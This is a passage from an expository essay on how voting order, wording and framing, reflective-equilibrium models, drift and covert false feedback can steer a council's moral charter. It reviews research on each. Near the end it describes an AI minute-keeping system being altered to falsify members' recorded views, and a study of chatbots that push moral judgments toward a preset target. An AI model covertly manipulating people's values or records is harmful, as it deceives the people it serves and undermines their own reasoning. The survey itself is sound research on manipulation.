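McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a chain of votes exists but doesn't limit its length. Feld and colleagues found that how far a chair could get in practice depends on the spread of opinion. A median line is a line across the graph with no more than half of the members' favorite points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center marks the middle of opinion, and its radius measures how far the group is from having a point that no other can defeat. Each vote can move the charter at most twice this radius farther from the center.

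For Ines, Jonas and Kofi, the yolk is the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle formed by their favorite points, and its radius is about 2.9. Three votes could therefore move the charter up to 17.7 farther from the center, and the chair in the example moved it about 12.5 farther. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups and probably to shrink as members join. If a council's yolk had a radius of 0.5, three votes could add at most 3 to that distance, and a chair with extreme aims would need an implausibly long series of amendments that swing from one side to the other.

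Ordinary rules of procedure reduce the chair's power further. If she must announce the whole agenda beforehand and the members think ahead, she can move the charter outward by at most four times the radius. A limit on the size of each amendment restricts her more the farther out she gets. If the existing charter must be in the last vote, as British and American parliamentary practice normally requires, she can move it outward by at most twice the radius. In the example, she would fail under this last rule because all three members would vote to restore (5, 13).

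All these limits restrain movement away from the center. The chair can still move the charter to any point closer to the center in at most two votes. This is reassuring if the center is a good place to be, but its location depends only on the members' opinions. If all eleven members share a prejudice, their favorite points will cluster around it and the yolk will be there too. The limits protect the members from the chair, but they don't protect the herders, who have no vote.

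Feld and colleagues also observe that competition among several agents tends to produce centrist outcomes. They conclude that McKelvey's result matters most where nobody competes with the person setting the agenda. If any council member could put forward a motion, Ines could propose a return to (5, 13) as soon as the third amendment passed, and everyone would vote for it. A rival within the council would need much less power to do this than Christiano's Alice and Bob have, since they can fight a war.

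### Simulated reflection

The committee votes, but it doesn't reflect, because nobody revises an opinion after noticing a conflict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a computer model of the revision itself. An agent starts with a set of opinions, which they call commitments, from a fixed list of sentences. Some of the sentences logically imply others. The agent also adopts a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. A score measures how good the combination is, and it has three parts:

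- account, or how closely the implications of the theory match the agent's commitments
- systematicity, or how much the theory implies with how few principles
- faithfulness, or how well the present commitments respect the ones that the agent began with

The modeler gives each part a weight. The agent first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats both steps until nothing changes. If two options tie, the program chooses at random.

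Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example close to Maria's. An agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third beliefs and contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and gives up the belief that the bystander may divert the trolley. A greater weight on faithfulness would make that belief harder to give up.

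Since no step can lower the score, the agent always stops somewhere. This rules out by design a possibility that appears in the post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, that a person's conclusions never settle and wander forever among several positions. Where the agent stops can still depend on luck. In one case that Beisbart and colleagues ran, she began with five opinions and had two available principles that contradicted each other. Each principle implied three of the opinions and conflicted with one. The two resulting equilibria scored equally well, and random choices determined which one she reached.

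Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting opinions, and 95 percent of the runs ended at the best score possible from that start. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88 percent of the runs did. So if two agents in this model disagree at the end, it is usually not because one of them reasoned badly by the model's own standard.

### How often different starts ended together

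Freivogel used the same model to find out how often agents agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only the runs that ended in what he calls a full equilibrium, which requires the best possible score and a theory that implies all of the agent's final commitments and nothing else. About half of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium.

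Freivogel first checked whether a single starting point always led to the same endpoint, and it did in 77 percent of these cases. In the other 23 percent, the same opinions and arguments could lead to more than one full equilibrium, depending on how the program broke ties. He then took the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had exactly one possible endpoint. The two agents in each pair faced the same arguments but started from different opinions, and they reached the same endpoint in 648 pairs, or 27 percent.

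He also used a weaker standard, under which two positions are compatible if they can be combined without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7 percent to 31 percent, so most pairs still contradicted each other at the end.

In a second experiment, Freivogel used 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each set. In the typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different endpoints. He considers this good news for the method, because it answers critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. A council may find the results less reassuring, because in all 30 sets every sentence appeared in some endpoint and its negation in another. If one of the sentences had been about helping the herders, some agents would have finished their reflection in favor of it and others against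 it.

Across the five weightings Freivogel tried, the share of pairs that ended in the same place ranged from 15 percent, when faithfulness had a heavy weight, to 34 percent, when systematicity did. Agents who care a lot about simple, powerful theories agree more often because there are few such theories. But agreement that comes from a shared taste for simplicity is weak evidence that the conclusion is right, as Carlsmith's doubts about simple principles suggest.

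The 27 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for real people, because Freivogel's model uses only seven sentences, and they have no content. He notes that one detailed application of the method to a real principle would easily involve over a hundred sentences, far too many for the computer to search. He expects ties, and with them multiple endpoints, to be more common in such cases. His agents also never talk to each other, and he leaves open whether talking would make their views converge or polarize.

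A more important limitation for the council is that order hardly matters in this model. The agent sees every sentence and argument at once, and her path matters only because of the random choices. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) presents a model in which cases arrive one at a time, as they do in a philosophy seminar or a council meeting. When a case conflicts with an agent's principle, she can ignore her intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Two agents with the same intuitions and the same principle may choose differently at the first conflict and never return to agreement.

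Baumgaertner and Lassiter made their assumptions favorable to agreement, for example by guaranteeing that every agent reaches an equilibrium of her own, but their agents still tended to diverge. Sharing intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but did not always remove it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, they do so largely through interaction, which the agents lacked. If that's right, agreement among the council's members after long discussion might show mainly that they influenced one another. Experiments on people would be needed to learn whether they did so with good arguments.

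### A simple model of drift

The simulated agents stop when their opinions reach equilibrium, but the council revises its charter every ten years. A small model can illustrate how these revisions add up, using round figures rather than estimates from data.

Let x(t) be the position of the charter after t revisions on a single scale, such as how strictly it treats people who keep animals, with the original charter at zero. Each revision works as follows:

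x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + b + noise

The noise represents accidental influences, such as a drafter's taste in adjectives. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, s, is roughly the size of a typical accident. The number b represents a steady push from an incumbent who wants the charter to become stricter. The number k represents the pull of an outside check, such as a rival. If k is 0.1, the check undoes a tenth of the accumulated change at each revision.

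Without a check or a push, the charter follows a random walk, like the walkers in the Forethought essay. Its typical distance from the start keeps growing, to s√t after t revisions, or 10s after 100. With a check of k = 0.1, the distance levels off near 2.3s, where the check undoes about as much as new accidents add. It gets most of the way there in ten revisions.

Suppose the incumbent pushes the charter by a tenth of a typical accident at each revision, so that b = 0.1s. Without a check, the pushes add up to 0.1s × t. After 100 revisions this is 10s, the same as the typical drift. After 400 revisions it is 40s, twice the typical drift of 20s. With k at 0.1, the same push shifts the average position by only s, however long it continues. The table also shows a much weaker check for comparison.

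| Strength of check (k) | Typical drift after 100 revisions | Shift from push after 100 revisions | Typical drift in the long run | Shift from push in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 10s | no limit | no limit |
| 0.01 | 6.6s | 6.3s | 7.1s | 10s |
| 0.1 | 2.3s | s | 2.3s | s |

Weakening a check increases the effect of steering more than it increases drift. If the check's strength, k, falls to a tenth of its value, long-run drift roughly triples, while the shift from the push grows tenfold. Drift grows less because accidents partly cancel each other. A council that has lost most but not all of its outside criticism should therefore worry more about a patient incumbent than about accidents.

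The incumbent is also hard to catch from the charter's position alone. After 25 revisions without a check, the push has moved the charter by 2.5s, and accidents alone would typically have moved it by 5s. Someone who finds the charter far from where it began can't tell from the distance whether anyone intended it. Statisticians often look for an effect about twice the size of typical chance variation, which here takes 400 revisions, or 4,000 years at one revision every ten years. Someone reading minutes and private letters would probably catch the incumbent much sooner.

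The council's own reasoning might supply a pull, if good arguments reliably bring a mistaken charter back. The simulations of reflective equilibrium give only limited support for this, since their agents move towards coherence and there are many coherent positions. Faithfulness does pull the simulated agents back towards the opinions they started with. But if each new council starts from the charter it inherits, faithfulness limits the size of each revision and not their sum, so ten councils can each be very faithful to the one before and together end up far from the first. Always measuring faithfulness against the original charter would stop this, but it would also preserve whatever was wrong with the original. The economist Robin Hanson worries about a similar process in whole societies, which he calls cultural drift.

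### What the check pulls towards

In the formula, the check pulls the charter towards zero. When the check comes from competition, zero is the position that survives competition, which may not be the right one. In the simulated market where agents were charged for long answers but not for wrong ones, the check pulled towards wrong answers. The strength of the pull, k, also differs between values. It would be large for errors that lose a council money or military strength, and close to zero for the treatment of the herders.

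The model can show when a bad check is worse than none. Suppose the council begins with the best possible charter and competition, acting as the check, pulls it towards a different one a distance g away. After 100 revisions with k at 0.1, the charter will have moved nearly the whole distance g and will fluctuate around that point by about 2.3s. Without the check, accidents alone will typically leave it 10s from the best charter. The check helps on balance if g is less than about 9.7s. If g is larger, the charter would stay closer to the best one by drifting.

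## Experiments on wording and order in moral judgment

According to List's theorem, order can change a verdict only if a person, taking claims one at a time, accepts several that can't all be true. The theorem doesn't predict how often people accept such conflicting claims, or whether training and careful thought resolve the conflict. Psychologists and philosophers have studied both questions, often with trolley cases, which set up this kind of conflict in a few sentences.

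Two of them resemble the cases that Freivogel's simulated agent faced. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar and most reject pushing the hiker, although each act kills one person to save five. Anyone who makes both judgments and thinks that similar acts deserve similar verdicts has to reject the diversion, accept the push, or find a difference between them.

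### Trolleys in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether the people best equipped to handle such conflicts are unaffected by order. They emailed members of American philosophy departments and comparison departments, and received usable answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

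Each respondent judged Switch and one other case, in random order. About half read Push as the other case, and the rest read Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Respondents rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

Respondents who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average (slightly good), while those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2 (slightly bad). The rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, had described the same pattern in earlier data. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, for consistency, but people who have just approved the switch don't go on to approve the push and accept rating the two acts differently.

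The order therefore also affected whether people saw any moral difference between the acts. The table shows the share of all respondents, philosophers and others together, who rated both acts the same.

| Pair of cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that a wish to be consistent causes part of the order effect. If so, more reflection of the usual kind may not help much, because the same wish drives reflective equilibrium. Someone who judged every case in isolation would have no reason to adjust their judgment of Switch after condemning Push.

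### Time to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the respondents to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. These respondents had to wait 15 seconds after reading each scenario before answering, with no time limit after that. The instructions seem to have worked, because the median time on the first trolley case rose from 49 seconds to 98.

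Those who had to reflect were also less likely to rate their two cases alike (39 percent, compared with 54 percent of the others), but order affected the two groups about equally. Since the extra time changed people's answers, inattention is not a convincing explanation for the order effect.

Still, a minute and a half is very little time for a question that some philosophers have worked on for decades. The experiment is good evidence that a short pause and a reminder to consider alternatives are not enough. A council that spent a month on its charter might do better, but this study doesn't show whether it would.

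### Lives saved and lives lost

The same respondents then answered two questions that tested the effect of wording. In the first, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some respondents read that Program A will certainly save 200 people, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same programs described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people will die under Program A. The second question had the same structure but concerned a nuclear accident. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the original version of the disease problem in 1981, and it has become the standard example of a framing effect.

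On the first of the two questions, 32 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved, and 79 percent when it was about deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. Many of the philosophers must have recognized the problem, since 62 percent said they were familiar with framing effects.

A possible defense is that the two wordings don't mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the "saved" wording than in the "die" wording, and the respondents are being sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each respondent answered a second question with the opposite wording, and those answers were closer to the ones given under the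 wording they saw first. If Mandel's reading explained the results, the wording should have had the same effect on the second question as on the first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

The second answers show that wording and order can combine, since the wording of the first question influenced the first answer, which then influenced the second. If a council first read about the herders in a paragraph about "losses", its reaction to that paragraph might affect how it judges a later item with neutral wording.

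### The dispute about expertise

Much of this research is part of an argument about whether philosophers may rely on their intuitions about cases. When early experiments showed that laypeople's intuitions were unstable, many philosophers replied that laypeople's errors are little evidence of how experts would err, just as a beginner's blunders are little evidence of how a chess master would play. This reply, known as the expertise defense, matters to the council too, since an obvious remedy for path dependence would be to appoint people who are good at moral reasoning.

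Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the remedy works. Philosophers who specialized in ethics, knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion about it showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts alike when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent.

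That doesn't mean ethicists are worse, since the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Philosophers as a whole also showed a faint trend towards smaller order effects than other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people, though they haven't found the level at which the protection begins. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, to change her answer because of the order.

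Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report results somewhat more favorable to the experts. In a preregistered study, they tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases, each built into a moral scenario. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and Carl can lure it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending about the fisherman being killed.

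Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but the difference could have been chance. In the individual scenarios, the philosophers showed a clear effect only in the one modeled on the disease problem, while the laypeople also showed one in the shark scenario. When Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for running several tests, Wiegmann said that they had not and that the shark result would not have survived a correction. He would still bet on it replicating.

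The two research teams agree that philosophers are susceptible to framing in the disease problem. They disagree about whether philosophers are less susceptible than other people, and Schwitzgebel wondered whether sampling error or differences in the materials could explain the disagreement. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may do better on some biases, but that nobody can know which ones without testing each bias. A council could run those tests before choosing its members, although the members would then be experts only in resisting the biases that were tested.

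### From cases to principles

A charter consists mostly of principles, so the council has more reason to worry if the order of cases can affect principles too. The usual justification for treating Push and Switch differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. In Push, the hiker's body is the means of stopping the boxcar, whereas the person on the sidetrack in Switch dies as a side effect.

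At the end of an earlier questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) asked respondents whether they accepted the doctrine. By then, everyone had read all versions of the cases. The doctrine was accepted by 62 percent of philosophers who had read Switch before Push, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first.

The difference was larger when the order of a second pair of cases encouraged the same judgment. These cases were about moral luck, as when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to distinguish between the cases, 70 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both came in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

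Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill may lie less in applying stable principles than in finding good principles to defend verdicts that the order of presentation has already influenced. If he is right, the council's drafters could write an elegant justification for either charter, so the quality of their reasoning would be no evidence that the order of the agenda hadn't mattered.

But in 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to replicate the result. This time, 59 percent of the philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 percent after reading it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. Only 66 philosophers were new to the research and had been in conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a proper comparison. The later questionnaire also included disease cases and left out moral luck cases, which might matter. The 2012 evidence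 was already mixed, since the order of cases affected philosophers' acceptance of a principle about moral luck but not of one about killing and letting die.

The 2015 study did find one effect on a principle, but it came from the choice of cases, not their order. Philosophers judged whether harming one person to help several is better or worse if the harm is personal and face to face. Of those who had read Drop, 32 percent called the personal way better, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. Order has repeatedly affected verdicts on cases in large groups, so the evidence for that effect is strong. The evidence that order affects principles is much weaker, and the 70 and 28 percent should count as a striking result that may not hold up.

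Aaron Maltais, a reader of Schwitzgebel's 2012 post, suggested explaining the order effect to the philosophers and letting them reconsider. This is close to the test for harmful path dependence that the council could apply to itself. Schwitzgebel didn't know whether the information would reduce the effect or enlarge it by making people keener to appear consistent. He added that even if the philosophers' answers stabilized, they might do so for the wrong reasons.

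### How many verdicts change

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepted that irrelevant factors influence moral judgments and asked how often they determine the judgment. She counts order as a kind of frame. Participants in an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron read two versions of a story in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. When participants read the stranger version first, 88 percent judged the lie to the friend to be worse, compared with 66 percent when they read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from the difference that there is a 22 percent chance that order determined a given participant's answer and a 78 percent chance that it made no difference.

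Demaree-Cotton repeated this for about 30 significant effects in the published studies. On average, 80 percent of verdicts would have been the same under the other frame. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support, and he gave 45 percent as an example of a chance of error that would be too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent reliability is probably good enough for provisional trust. Her average also leaves out the cases where researchers looked for an effect and found none.

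However, the difference between two groups' approval rates can understate how many people a frame affects. Suppose a change of frame moves 30 people in a hundred from approval to disapproval and 10 the other way. The groups will differ by 20 points, although the frame affects 40 people's judgments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups doesn't give the probability that a frame determined one person's judgment. They also criticize Demaree-Cotton for missing many published studies.

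Their own meta-analysis covers 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It examines only wording that emphasizes good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lost, not order. The average effect was half a standard deviation. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results were suspiciously close to the usual threshold for significance. Correcting for the missing studies by adding 93 hypothetical results lowered the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations.

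McDonald and colleagues take this as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. Yet the two estimates are close. If opinion is about evenly divided, a shift of half a standard deviation changes the verdicts of roughly 20 people in a hundred, and a shift of 0.22 standard deviations changes about 9. In addition, more than four-fifths of the effects in the meta-analysis come from the disease problem or variants of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded such studies because asking which program someone favors is different from asking which is right.

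To find out how many people change their minds, experimenters have to show the same people both versions. Most don't, because participants may notice the manipulation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of moral framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

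A majority vote can magnify an effect of 9 or 20 percent. If each of the council's eleven members independently has a 45 percent chance of voting to abandon the herders under one wording and a 55 percent chance under another, the chance of a majority for abandoning them rises from 37 to 63 percent. If the members' chances are 40 and 60 percent, the council's chance rises from about 25 to 75 percent. The magnification disappears if the members are nearly unanimous to begin with. It is greatest on closely divided questions, where the charter is most likely to record the result of a single vote.

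Demaree-Cotton raised another worry about her own estimate. Outside the laboratory, people encounter a particular wording, order and choice of examples all at once. If these three influences were independent and each determined a fifth of verdicts, together they would determine nearly half. She knew of no experiments on how these influences combine.

### Which verdicts change

Order doesn't affect all verdicts equally. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reviews earlier experiments and proposes that order can change verdicts only on acts people normally accept, and only when they rejected the proposed act in the case just before. An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's survey fits this rule well. When people read Switch first, 94 percent found it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78 percent when they had just considered pushing a man off a footbridge. Approval of the push was 46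 percent in one order and 48 percent in the other. The 2015 results fit slightly less well, since ratings of Push and Drop also softened slightly after Switch, but the effect on Switch was by far the largest.

If the rule holds in general, a chair can more easily use the order of cases to make a group stricter than to make it more lenient. To turn the council against the herders, she might start with a slaughterhouse that everyone finds appalling and bring up the herders immediately afterwards. Starting with something harmless would do little to make an appalling practice acceptable. If a long series of meetings always opened with the worst case, the group could gradually forbid many ordinary things.

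Strong convictions seem to offer some protection against framing effects. Demaree-Cotton cites research from outside ethics in which these effects shrink or vanish when people hold firm attitudes or are personally involved. She expects the same for everyday moral questions but notes that researchers still need to confirm it. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau plausibly insists that no change of wording could alter his belief that torturing a child is wrong.

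People's judgments about what matters may also be more stable than their judgments about how much it matters. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether a feature of a case was morally relevant. The council's members could all agree, however the question was worded, that animals' suffering and the herders' way of life both count, but they would still have to weigh one against the other. Framing can affect that weighing without changing any verdict, because it can change how strongly people hold an intuition, as *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out. A council that only counts votes might not notice, but one that trades concerns off against each other would be using the wrong weights.

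So order or wording alone seems fairly unlikely to produce a monstrous charter. They are more likely to affect the council's judgment about the herders, because few members will have firm opinions about them and the question involves two serious, conflicting considerations. New technology will probably raise many such questions, about which nobody has had time to form a conviction.

### Ratings and convictions

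Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured each person's answers within a single sitting, so a change from 3.2 to 4.2 on their questionnaire does not show a change in anyone's lifelong values. A philosopher who rated Switch a little more harshly after reading Push may have forgotten about it within hours. The experiments also leave out most of what people mean by reflection, such as hearing colleagues' objections and returning to a case a year later.

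The cases are artificial as well. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article asked whether people's verdicts on short written dilemmas are any guide to how they would act. Wiegmann mentioned a study that placed people inside the dilemma in virtual reality, where they were more willing to sacrifice a life. The philosopher Alastair Norcross answered that behavior isn't a reliable measure of moral belief either, since most people sometimes do what they think is wrong.

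Horvath argued that bias would be a problem even if moral judgments weren't true or false and so couldn't be mistaken. If intuitions only reveal what people are committed to, irrelevant factors will often keep them from finding out what their commitments are. A council that thinks of reflection as discovering its own deepest wishes therefore needs protection from order effects as much as one that hopes to discover moral truth.

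That the effect is brief is less comforting in an institution than in a private person. The experiments don't show that a small push has a lasting effect, but a binding decision could make the effect last. If the members vote on Thursday and their sympathy for the herders would return by Friday, the charter will reflect Thursday's opinion until the next revision.

### Early movers and parallel worlds

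The order in which a whole field encounters cases may affect its judgments. The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised this possibility in a 2008 article about a variant of the trolley problem in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one person there. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley, and Otsuka wondered whether this is because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he taught his undergraduates a similar looping case straight after the footbridge case, a majority of those who voted judged turning the trolley impermissible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relation between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

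Such a conjecture is hard to test because philosophy has only one history. Researchers can instead give many groups the same starting point and let each develop separately. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this for taste in music in their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often called the Music Lab study. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song.

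Different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity with the visitors who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that came 26th among the independent visitors was first in one world and 40th in another. Early downloads, which were partly luck, led to more downloads later.

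In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Michael Macy and colleagues applied the same design to politics. In two experiments, they asked a total of 4,581 Democrats and Republicans about issues on which the parties had no established positions. Some groups answered without knowing what others thought. The others could see which party's supporters had so far been more favorable to each proposal.

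If the first few Democrats in a group happened to like a proposal, later Democrats tended to support it and later Republicans to oppose it. In another group, the early answers might go the other way, and the parties would switch sides on the same proposal. Social influence widened the gap between the parties, and chance differences in the early answers had a large effect on which side each party took. A participant who saw only her own group could easily have concluded that the proposal suited her party's values.

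Both studies show path dependence in groups. In the Music Lab, a single audience favored different songs in different worlds. In the political experiments, the makeup of the two camps stayed the same while their opinions switched sides. The second result is more troubling for value reflection because people usually think their political views, unlike their taste in songs, follow from their principles.

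In the Music Lab, influence had the least effect on songs that independent listeners clearly loved or disliked, just as order in the trolley experiments has the least effect on verdicts that people already hold firmly. Macy and colleagues chose issues without settled party positions, so their results don't imply that a few early movers could now reverse the parties' positions on abortion. The results do make it more plausible that some alignments that now seem natural began by accident. Participants saw only which side their party was on and never argued with one another. Discussion might have corrected some accidents or entrenched them.

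For the council, who speaks first may therefore matter as much as which item comes first. On an unfamiliar question, two members with an early opinion could set the direction for the other nine, who might then sincerely find principles to support it. Researchers have since looked for similar order effects in debates between AI systems. Chance determined the early movers in the experiments of Salganik and Macy, but an incumbent could choose them, or even tamper with the answers people believe they have given.

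## Experiments on who runs the process

Psychologists who study order and wording usually don't care which way their participants move, but a chair who wants the herders cut off needs to move the members in a direction she chose beforehand. She also needs to keep them there until they vote, preferably without their noticing. Several research teams have tried to do this to their participants, using methods that range from a magic trick to a weekend of organized discussion.

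### Opinions that people never gave

The crudest method is to give people a false record of what they think, without any argument. In 2005, psychologists in Sweden showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they then presented the rejected face as the participant's choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

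Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some rated their agreement with abstract moral principles from 1 to 9, and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. A participant who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

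Participants detected only 47 percent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. Their unanimous ratings showed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

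People were more likely to correct reversed answers they had marked near the ends of the scale, which fits the finding that firm convictions resist framing. But nearly a third of the reversed answers at the very ends still went uncorrected, and people who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching them than others. A council therefore couldn't protect itself by appointing members who say they have firm principles.

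Hall and colleagues doubt that the participants simply lacked real opinions on these questions, because the issues were prominent in the Swedish news and the typical reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. A more plausible defense of the participants is that people reasonably trust a form they have just filled in. If it shows that they favor surveillance, they may assume they misread the question earlier and say something sensible in support of the answer in front of them. People can also defend a position to a stranger for a minute without holding it, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

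### A week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, that looked for such a change. Participants rated 12 political proposals on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter went over four answers with them, including the altered two. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how often the new rating fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original.

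| Original answer | Minutes later (experiment 1 / 2) | A week later (experiment 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Never altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The first row exaggerates the method's effect, since people probably accepted the alterations to opinions they held loosely. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones, because the software picked which answers to alter at random. By that measure, the alteration moved ratings by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, about 5 points remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second. This effect is modest, but the experimenters had offered no arguments.

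Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the others also had to give reasons. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further towards it. But the group that gave reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, and across all altered answers the two groups didn't clearly differ in how far they moved. If the council's members have to write a justification for every clause, some may notice that they never held the view they are defending, but those who don't notice will probably become more attached to it.

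Participants who did well on three short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers corrected slightly more alterations. Self-rated involvement in politics made no difference in the second experiment, although political activists had done better on current issues in the park.

Evidence on whether the method can change votes is mixed. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on the issues that divided the two coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent of participants accepted an overall score that placed them closer to the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for the moment. *A massive experiment on choice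 blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions, but people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't detected the alteration. People may partly notice a change without objecting to it, so an unexplained loss of confidence might be a useful warning sign.

If an AI system keeps the council's minutes and reminds each member what she said about the herders ten years ago, whoever controls that system could use the same method on all the members at once by altering the minutes. This kind of steering is at least easy to expose, because a member who has kept her own notes can compare them with the minutes.

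### A chatbot with a hidden target

Members can keep their own notes, but they have to talk to reflect together, and they may well do some of that talking with AI systems. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can push people's moral judgments in a preset direction.

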